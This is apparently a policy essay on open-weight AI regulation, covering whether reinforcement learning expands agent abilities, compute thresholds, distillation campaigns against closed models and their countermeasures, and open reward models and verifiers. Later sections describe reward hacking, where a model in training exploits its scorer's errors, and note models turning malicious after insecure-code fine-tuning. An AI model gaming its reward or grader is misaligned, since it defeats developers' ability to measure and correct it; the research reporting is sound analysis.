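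A plausible reason for this limit is that training has nothing to reinforce on a problem the model never solves, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains. The paper also argues that trainers can move the limit by giving the model some outside structure that leads it towards the hard problems. ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, had already challenged Yue and colleagues by training for much longer on more varied tasks. Its researchers reported that the trained model solved some problems the base model failed on however many times it tried. A 2026 survey, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, still describes the base model's limits as "largely unbreached" by this kind of training.

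Most of that evidence comes from mathematics and programming puzzles, which a model answers in one go. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that could search for information. Some questions need two searches in order. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first find out who the director is. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions and gave each version 64 attempts at every test problem, with up to five searches per attempt.

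| Test problems (100 of each) | Solvable before | Solvable after reinforcement learning | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches in order | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expands what an agent can do. Fine-tuning the same model to imitate expert solutions to the same 200 questions made it worse at sequential searches, lowering its score from 77 to 73.

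The effect is small, though. In the mathematics row, three problems moved each way when nothing had really changed, so much of the movement is noise. A problem that the model solves 1% of the time will also look unsolvable slightly more than half the time, because all 64 attempts will fail. Across both kinds of search question, ten were gained and two lost, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about one time in fifty. This is suggestive, but it comes from one small model searching ten paragraphs at a time.

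For long tasks the distinction may not matter much anyway. Suppose a job takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right half the time. It will finish the job about once in a million attempts, which for any practical purpose means never. If training raises each step to 95%, it finishes 36% of the time:

$$0.5^{20} \approx 10^{-6}, \qquad 0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

The base model could already do every step, so one could say the training only made it more reliable, though anyone using the agent would say it had learned to do the job. This fits Zhai and colleagues' own finding that training shifted the model towards strategies it already had and mostly improved how it used the information it retrieved.

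If reinforcement learning only draws out abilities the base model already has, pre-training sets a ceiling on what the agent can do, and a compute threshold on pre-training is a sensible way to control that ceiling. Testers could also estimate it before release by letting the base model try dangerous tasks many times. But an attacker who can check the results can use the model's rare successes without further training. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles. They thought this number of attempts could be feasible for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

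If reinforcement learning adds new ability, the ceiling on what a released model can do rises with the compute people use after release, so a threshold has to count that compute too. For single-answer problems, Yue and colleagues have the stronger case so far. For agents, a regulator would be unwise to rely on a fixed ceiling, because a long task can go from practically impossible to routine without the model learning any step from scratch.

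### Which narrow models matter

All of these agents started from general language models. Proposals for an open tier often allow narrow models too. Whether those models leak agentic capability depends on how they became narrow.

The weights of a model trained from scratch only to predict protein structures are a bad starting point for a general agent. The model takes in sequences of amino acids and produces the positions of atoms, so its training data contains no sentences or command lines. Someone who wanted an agent would have to teach it language from the beginning, and would save almost none of the cost that starting from V3's weights saves. The same is true of a driving model trained only on camera images and steering. Such projects can still pass on engineering methods and experienced staff to agent developers, and a biological model may be dangerous in its own field.

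Coding and mathematics models are usually general language models with extra training, and they keep most of what they started with. DeepSeek made six small reasoning models from other companies' weights, two from Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics series, and the rest from ordinary Qwen and Llama models. *daVinci-Env* found that the choice also matters little when training a specialist, since its software agent started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-32B and beat rivals built on the coding version. A rule that opened coding models and closed general ones of the same size would therefore do very little. A driving model is also a general model with extra training if its developer started from a model that already handled text.

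Training a general model on one skill doesn't automatically improve the others. Zhai and colleagues' search training didn't change performance in mathematics. Bad behaviour can spread further than skill. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes models that gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects after researchers fine-tuned them to write insecure code.

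European law defines a general-purpose model by what it can do. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, including code, or turn text into images or video. This criterion still applied in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). A model that can competently do only a narrow set of tasks falls outside the definition even at 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's examples include transcribing speech, playing chess and modelling the weather.

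This works well for a chess model but less well for a general language model that a company has trained until it does little but transcribe speech, because the old abilities may be easy to bring back. Bengio and colleagues note that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can restore knowledge that developers have made a model unlearn. For an open tier, a regulator should ask what data and starting weights went into a model, as well as what it can do on the day of release.

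### Counting compute when one model builds on another

The Commission's one-third guideline, under which a person who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties, would almost never apply to the training in this section. If another company had made R1 from V3, it would have used about 5% of the original chip-hours. If a model's size stays the same, a third of the compute means roughly a third of the original tokens, so somebody modifying Qwen3-4B would need to train it on about 12 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The mixture of 430,000 recorded attempts would total about 21.5 billion tokens if each attempt averaged 50,000, which is less than 0.2% of that.

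The European Commission made the limit relative to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that. Turning a chatbot into a competent agent could plausibly meet that test with a tiny fraction of the compute.

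Whether successive runs add up depends on who carries them out. The Commission treats everything the original developer does after the start of pre-training as work on the same model, so that compute accumulates. When a developer builds on existing weights, the compute behind those weights also counts towards the 10^25 FLOP line for systemic risk. But the rules for people who modify someone else's model give no method for adding up a chain of them. Suppose each person in the chain adds just under a third of all the compute spent so far. After eight of them the total has grown almost tenfold:

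$$\left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^{8} \approx 10$$

A model could go from 10^24 to nearly 10^25 FLOP this way without any of the eight taking on a developer's duties. If the Commission instead measured each contribution against only the first model, the total would grow more slowly but still have no limit.

The Commission's systemic-risk total leaves out the compute that went into a teacher model used for distillation, into reward models, and into publicly available synthetic data. A developer who generates practice data privately has to count the compute used, including for discarded attempts, while one who downloads the same data from a public site counts nothing for producing it. Aguirre's plan, which adds up compute along the whole chain and includes the teacher's, would close most of these gaps in principle.

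Even an exact sum of pre-training and further training would not have revealed the Qwen2.5 agents' improvement from 34.4 to 62.4, because the further training was too small relative to the pre-training to change the total much.

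## Distillation between closed and open models

Many of the open agents in the previous section learned partly by copying recorded work by other models, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-5.2. This is distillation, and it usually takes three steps:

1. The developer writes or collects questions and tasks, sends them to the teacher, and saves the replies. For an agent, each record includes the commands the teacher issued and the results it got back.
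2. The developer filters the records, for example by dropping wrong answers, duplicates, and tasks the student can already do.
3. The developer fine-tunes the student to predict the teacher's text one token at a time, as in pre-training.

A distillation project can be small. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes one from 2024 at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there picked about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's closed model o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and trained Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples.

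The leakage objection relies on distillation in two ways. A closed model's abilities can pass into an open student, as in the Shanghai case, and an open model can be the teacher for an agent that somebody else builds. Closing the open tier would affect these two routes very differently.

### Text and probabilities

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. Customers of a paid service normally see only the token the model picked, though some services also show the probabilities of a few likely alternatives. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can read every probability at each step.

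Let *p*(*v*) be the teacher's probability for token *v*, and *q*(*v*) the student's. Training on the teacher's text reduces −ln *q*(*y*), where *y* is the token the teacher actually wrote. Training on the full probabilities reduces

$$-\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln q(v)$$

If the teacher picks its tokens at random according to *p*, training on its text gives the student the same target on average as training on its full probabilities, but with more noise. Suppose a teacher working at a command line would list the files 70% of the time, run the tests 20% of the time and open the manual 10% of the time. One recorded attempt shows only one of these choices, so the student would need many similar recordings to learn the proportions that a single list of probabilities contains. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean popularised training on full probabilities in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015).

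With the teacher's weights, a developer can also have the student attempt a problem and have the teacher compute how likely it would have been to write each of the student's tokens, which corrects the student on its own mistakes. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's test of this method on an 8-billion-parameter model, using AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard problems from an American school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 55.0 to 67.6 and took 17,920 chip-hours. Distillation from a larger Qwen3 model, starting from the same point, raised the score to 74.4 and took 1,800 chip-hours.

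An open teacher model gives the student more information per example, and its owner can't revoke anyone's access. But closed teachers are usually stronger, which matters more to many developers.

### What students gain

DeepSeek's paper on R1 compares learning from a teacher with learning by trial and error. DeepSeek fine-tuned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. It also trained the same base model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without a teacher.

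Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) achieved a good part of the improvement with the thousand examples in s1. They started from 59,000 questions, removed those that were badly formatted or that unmodified Qwen models could already answer, and then chose from the rest across subjects, favouring questions that needed long reasoning. Gemini, Google's closed model, wrote the reasoning. A later version, s1.1, replaced it with reasoning from R1, an open model. GPQA Diamond, in the last column, is a set of graduate-level science questions.

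| Training of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model | Examples | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | None from a teacher | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| Distilled from R1 | 800,000 | 72.6 | 62.1 |
| s1, with Gemini's reasoning | 1,000 | 56.7 | 59.6 |
| s1.1, with R1's reasoning | 1,000 | 56.7 | 63.6 |
| R1 itself, for comparison | | 79.8 | 71.5 |

The s1 scores were obtained with a technique that makes the model work for longer. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so small differences in that column mean little. The difference between 47.0 and 72.6 is much too large to dismiss for that reason, and it fits the earlier finding by Yue and colleagues that a student can learn ways of reasoning its base model lacked.

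s1's performance depended heavily on the choice of training examples. Without the trick, it scored 50.0 on AIME when trained with the chosen thousand, 36.7 with a random thousand, and 53.3 with all 59,000. Training on the chosen thousand took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, far less compute than would trigger monitoring under MIRI's draft agreement.

Reinforcement learning may still work at this size, despite DeepSeek's result. In March 2025 Alibaba released QwQ-32B, which it had trained with much more reinforcement learning, and reported a score of 79.5 on AIME, about level with R1. But Alibaba said little about the checkpoint it started from, which may already have been trained on another model's outputs.

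Smaller students are harder to handle with a compute threshold. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5 on AIME, higher than the much larger model trained without a teacher. By the 6ND rule, its base model took somewhat under 10^24 FLOP to train, so the student would have qualified for an open tier capped at 10^24, although its teacher, at about 4 × 10^24, would not. Aguirre's accounting would exclude the student too, because it adds the teacher's compute to the student's.

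Evidence from 2023 suggested the opposite. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the fine-tuned models' replies as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models hardly improved on tests of knowledge and programming, because they had learned ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy. Training on examples of one kind of question did improve performance on that kind. The paper concluded that open developers would do better to build stronger base models than to imitate proprietary ones.

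Developers have since built the stronger base models that "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" called for in 2023. The smallest model in that study was GPT-2. DeepSeek's smallest distilled model is about the same size, but its base model had been trained on trillions of tokens, many of them mathematical. After distillation it scored 28.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Training data also now includes the teacher's reasoning steps, from which a student model can learn a method, and developers can check answers in mathematics and code before using them. The 2023 finding that imitation adds little capability probably still holds for facts that a small model never learned and has no room to store.

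Developers have most recently used distillation to train agents. AsiaOne reports that in February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for groups of agents working together on programming problems, then using the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work. According to 许, in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic found that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning solved 71.8%.

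The difference is 43 problems out of 500. That is a good reason for a closed developer to hide its model's reasoning, though the student model did well without it. Anthropic ran this test on its own model while arguing for stronger defences. Without the student's score before distillation, we can't tell how much it gained from Claude in total.

### Fraudulent accounts

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others were distilling their models without permission. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack of 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic gave the most detail in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), where it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a 10 June letter to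 Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign between April and June, with nearly 25,000 accounts.

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |

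Every figure in the table comes from Anthropic. The Alibaba row is based on press accounts of the letter by The Next Web (*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*) and Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*).

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of ordinary customers. Alibaba's alleged total averages about 1,150 exchanges per account, or fewer than 20 a day over two months, so each account's use would look like an ordinary programmer's. Anthropic says it detected the campaigns from thousands of near-identical prompts across coordinated accounts. It traced them through network addresses, payment details and account data that matched the public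 profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished reply, or to grade answers so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning. Other requests produced new tasks for training a student model.

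If Anthropic's account is accurate, it shows that the companies used Claude heavily, but not how much their models improved as a result. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are fewer than a fifth of the examples it prepared for its own small student models. Even if each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 10,000 tokens, the total would be 288 billion, under 1% of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen3. But s1 shows that a thousand good examples can matter, so the small number of exchanges doesn't prove that they contributed little.

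### How much of China's progress it explains

The American government makes a much stronger claim. In a joint advisory from September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) name six companies and call distillation the "core" of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies say DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the value of the data taken from American models.

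Parts of the advisory don't fit the models' release dates. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Of the listed models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o had clearly come out by then. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, both after the stated period. The agencies may mean the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but data from models that didn't exist yet can't have lowered the cost of the original V3.

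DeepSeek had denied an earlier form of the accusation. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It conceded that V3's training data included some web pages containing text by those models.

China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory a day later, calling the allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. It said little about fraudulent accounts. Chen and Li (2026) complain in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article for the state-run *Global Times*, that the agencies published no evidence. They also repeat the ministry's July claim that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, again without naming any.

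An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms and data. Both sides could be partly right. The published experiments show that distillation can add a lot to a good base model, but they don't explain how the base model became good. Settling the question would require training a model like Kimi K3 with and without data from American models, and nobody has published such a test. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) noted in July that there was no evidence K3 had learned from Anthropic's Mythos. The advisory later named a different teacher, Claude Fable 5.

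### What Washington has done

Distillation isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' output to build competing models, though OpenAI allows some exceptions. American export controls did not cover distillation when Osmonbekov (2026) wrote about the Alibaba letter in June. According to RANE (2026), Anthropic asked Congress to tighten limits on China's access to American computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so that competitors could share information about attacks.

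So far the U.S. government has mostly issued warnings. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House published a memo in April accusing China-based groups of "industrial-scale" distillation, and that its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the campaigns let foreign developers release models that *appear* to match American ones. The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot over Kimi K3, and Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

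By mid-October, the US government had not added the accused developers to the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). The list restricts trade with foreign companies, and Zhipu, which does business as Z.AI, was already on it. On 16 November, Washington announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips. Four days later, two House committees concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and recommended penalizing those who extract them (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

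Congress has several bills before it. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that one would have the standards agency NIST define a distillation attack and write voluntary guidance on preventing it. In mid-November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass another, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using a list of Chinese models and models substantially derived from them, including by distillation. The ban on distilled models will be hard to enforce. An inspector can often recognise a fine-tuned copy because it starts with the original model's weights, but a model trained only on another model's text may share no weights with it.

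Closed developers have meanwhile acted against distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by about 90 to 99%. New customers can no longer edit a conversation to draw out hidden reasoning, a filter blocks attempts to extract it, and accounts that keep trying face tighter limits. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away. Most companies would rather keep a paying customer, and distillers that Anthropic blocks can go to a competitor with weaker defences.

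Nobody outside Anthropic has confirmed its figure of a 90 to 99% cut, and even a 99% cut may leave enough data for distillation. One percent of the exchanges in the Alibaba letter is 288,000, and s1 needed a thousand examples. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's figure refers to reasoning data and a single agentic task can take hundreds of exchanges. Still, reducing the volume of data will do more against a company trying to copy everything than against a small group that wants one skill and chooses its questions well.

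### Following and overtaking

A student that perfectly imitates its teacher is exactly as good as its teacher, which suggests that distillation can only follow. In practice filtering loosens this limit. Suppose a teacher solves a certain kind of problem 40% of the time. If the developer collects eight attempts at each problem and keeps only those that pass a check, the chance of having at least one correct example is

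$$1 - 0.6^{8} \approx 98\%$$

These examples contain only successes, so a student trained on them may become more reliable than the teacher on that kind of problem. The student can also learn from several teachers with different strengths, which the advisory says Chinese companies try to do. It can then improve through reinforcement learning on problems where a program checks the answer, and at that stage the teacher's ability no longer limits it.

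A student model can outperform its teacher, but it is harder to outperform the company that made the teacher. That company can filter its own model's outputs and retrain on them in the same way, and it can do so earlier, with the full output probabilities and usually with more chips. DeepSeek wrote that going beyond existing limits may still require stronger base models and larger reinforcement learning runs. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

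Representative Pat Harrigan, a sponsor of the NIST bill, worries about a slower way China could overtake American companies. He told Johnson that China may choose to stay 6 to 12 months behind for 5 to 10% of the cost, let American companies exhaust their investors, and then spend the money it saved. This could happen, but China would overtake them through that later spending, and distillation would only have lowered the cost of staying close behind until then.

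An open model can cause harm even if it lags behind the leading closed models. The House Homeland Security Committee says an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview's developer had judged it too dangerous for general release. NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open model in this field. Anthropic says Zhipu had distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models, but this claim rests on statements by Anthropic and an advisory.

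The general public could not query Mythos Preview, but withholding the strongest model evidently wasn't enough. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Zhipu distilled from models including GPT-5.5. A distiller can use any model that is on sale and has enough of a dangerous ability to give useful examples, even if another model had that ability first.

### What closing the open tier would stop

None of the distillation campaigns against Claude depended on a right to publish weights. MiniMax could have sent its 13 million requests even if it had planned to keep the student model private. Capability leaked this way comes from the closed tier, so it is a mistake to blame the open tier for it, as the leakage objection does. The effective controls are at the service that sells access: who may open an account, what the model reveals, and how quickly the company notices a suspicious pattern of requests.

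Publishing a distilled model's weights makes the leak worse. While the model stays on its developer's servers, the company whose model was copied faces one competitor. Once the weights are public, anyone can distill the model again, using its full output probabilities and without needing fraudulent accounts, and later improvements to Claude's defences can't prevent this. A rule against releasing strong distilled models would prevent this second round of copying wherever governments could enforce it.

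Some of the copying can be done without model weights. If the thousand s1 examples run to 10,000 tokens each, they fill a file of about 40 megabytes, which is small enough to email and wouldn't be covered by a rule about model weights.

Open teachers within the limit are less of a problem for a two-tier rule. The advisory lists one, gpt-oss-20b, among the American models from which Moonshot learned. OpenAI had published it under a permissive licence, so Moonshot had little need for illicit access. If a regulator limited the open tier to models trained with under 10^24 FLOP, an open teacher could pass on only what such a model can do. Distilling from it would make agents smaller and cheaper and, with filtering and reinforcement learning, somewhat better. A large jump in the open tier's ability would still require either a closed model that someone sells access to or better training methods.

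## Open reward models, verifiers and AI judges

Developers need a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, both to filter a teacher model's recorded attempts and to train a model by trial and error. They can download one base model and use it for almost everything, but each new skill needs its own practice tasks and scoring method. Scoring methods may therefore be scarcer than base models. According to the leakage objection, public reward models and verifiers are among the things an open tier spreads.

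For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy training environments. An environment is the setting in which a model practises, such as a code repository or an imitation of a website, and each task in it comes with instructions and a grader. Several interviewees said one task costs $200 to $2,000, so the $5.6 million that DeepSeek-V3's full training run cost would buy between 2,800 and 28,000 tasks. A simple imitation website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack.

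Buyers pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights to tasks, so they evidently value keeping them from competitors. In 2025 Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. Investors have followed, putting $40 million into Bespoke Labs in July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*) and $16 million in October into Plato, which builds simulated jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

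### Where a score comes from

A reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. It gives each answer a number *r*, and training adjusts those numbers to fit

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

A one-point lead means a 73% chance that *a* is the preferred answer, and a two-point lead means 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a score of 5 means nothing by itself.

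A verifier returns pass or fail, and one that checks only the final answer can reward bad work. In *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), experts checked models' answers to university science and engineering problems and found that 17% of the answers were right but rested on a faulty derivation.

An AI judge grades against written criteria, which lets developers train on questions with no single right answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studies a set-up in which the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Suppose a medical answer should name the right drug (weight 5), give the dose (weight 3) and say when to see a doctor (weight 2). An answer that leaves out only the dose earns 0.7.

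### How scores change the model

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to turn scores into updates. DeepSeek introduced it for a mathematics model and later used it for R1. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt's reward *R*ᵢ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts pass, earning 1 each, and the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are

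$$\frac{1 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx +1.73 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0 - 0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

The update makes the tokens of the two successful attempts more likely and those of the six failures less likely, in proportion to these numbers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If an agent issued two hundred commands and passed, the method therefore reinforces all of them, including the useless ones. Training can distinguish which commands helped only over many attempts.

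If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks the model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. At 2%, a group of eight attempts has a 15% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. A developer with a weak model has to find easier tasks or pay for many more attempts, so a public set of environments that suits one model can be useless for another.

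### What anyone can download

Nvidia has published the most complete set of these tools. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, its general model with 550 billion parameters, in June 2026 with training recipes, data, environments and the reward model used in its training. The environments cover tasks such as terminal use, office work, software engineering and search. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describe how Nvidia, for its smaller models, turned Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B into a reward model that writes a comparison of two answers before scoring them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super in 21 configurations of its NeMo Gym environments.

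The company Prime Intellect went further in letting others contribute. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's training software, along with a library for writing environments and a public site, the Environments Hub, where people share them. There are also many separate collections, such as SWE-Gym for software repair and Terminal-Bench for command-line work. Nvidia drew on SWE-Gym for Ultra's fine-tuning data.

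| Open scorer or environment | Size | What developers trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model made from Qwen3-235B | 235 billion parameters | Nemotron 3 Nano, Nemotron-Cascade 2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra's reward model | 550 billion parameters | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| NeMo Gym | 21 configurations | Nemotron 3 Super, over 1.2 million attempts |
| Environments Hub | Six subject areas in this run | INTELLECT-3, 106 billion parameters |
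| gpt-oss-120b as an AI judge | 120 billion parameters | Experimental 7-billion-parameter medical and science models |

INTELLECT-3 is the best evidence of what these tools can do, because Prime Intellect built it from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model that Zhipu had also post-trained itself. INTELLECT-3 scored 69.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, which was 8% better than Zhipu's own version. So an outside company with open tools matched the developer's own post-training, and on this test beat it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scorers, since Prime Intellect also fine-tuned the model on examples. The tools were free, but Prime Intellect used up to 512 H200s, which are more powerful than H100s, and MIRI's draft would leave only 16 H100s unregistered.

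### Open scorers against closed ones

Skywork-Reward-V2 (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a series of eight open reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, built from Qwen3 and Llama models and trained on 26 million preference pairs. The smallest averaged 70.9 over seven benchmarks, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (70.8) and GPT-4o (70.4) used as judges. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version averaged 79.3.

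Other comparisons give similar results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly tests whether a scorer can pick the one good answer out of four. *PRIME* tests whether a verifier detects bad reasoning as well as wrong answers. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a judge's verdicts on individual criteria matched the majority verdict of three leading closed models.

| Test | Strong open scorer | Strong closed scorer |
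|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (Llama), 84.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79.5 |
| PRIME | DeepSeek-V3.2, 87.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88.6 |
| Medical criteria | gpt-oss-120b, 92.1 | GPT-5, 92.6 |
| Science criteria | gpt-oss-120b, 92.1 | GPT-5, 93.0 |

These numbers slightly overstate how well the open models compare with closed ones. Liu and colleagues built Skywork specifically for this kind of test, while the closed models were general ones following a prompt, and Gemini led 89.8 to 77.6 on the mathematics part of RewardBench 2. The panel behind the last two rows included GPT-5.4, which may favor the same kinds of answers as OpenAI's other models. But any advantage closed developers have probably comes less from the accuracy of their graders than from the tasks they have bought and kept secret.

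General models also beat specialists on *PRIME*. The best dedicated verifier scored 74.3, while the general-purpose Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 82.7. Restricting products sold as verifiers would therefore not cover the general models that verify better.

### Does a more accurate scorer train a better model?

How much capability an open reward model leaks depends on how a developer uses it. Malik and colleagues had one model write 16 answers to each question and let each of 113 reward models choose the best. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of its choices. Choosing answers this way improves results without further training, so limits on training compute don't restrict it.

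The results were different when Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same starting model with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. The starting model averaged 54.1 over nine tasks. All the decent reward models, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, raised that average to about 60, and a better benchmark score within that range made little difference. Some top-ranked reward models barely helped because they came from a different line of models than the one being trained. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the best reward model's recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. On that evidence, publishing the recipe with its data leaks more capability than publishing the reward model's weights.

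*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that, in creative writing, judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, models trained with the quick judges wrote better, as scored by a larger quick judge. That larger judge may have favoured models trained with similar judges, and a follow-up with a different reference was inconclusive. Using a larger judge for training generally helped, even when the judge was already bigger than the model being trained.

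Accuracy seems to matter more in mathematics. Wang and colleagues found that a verifier's score on *PRIME* closely predicted how much a model improved when they trained with it (R² above 0.92). Rewarding only answers with sound reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's scores on three sets of competition problems by 7 to 9 points more than checking the final answer alone. Accuracy probably matters more here because a scorer's mistakes in mathematics are clear errors against a known answer, whereas a reward model for essays encodes preferences that may not suit the model it is training.

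### Training on the scorer's mistakes

A model in training will exploit whatever errors its scorer makes, which researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the first careful measurement of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its scores, and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The scores from the small models kept rising, while those from the large model rose, levelled off and then fell.

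When the language model writes many answers and keeps the top-scoring one, the large model's score roughly follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

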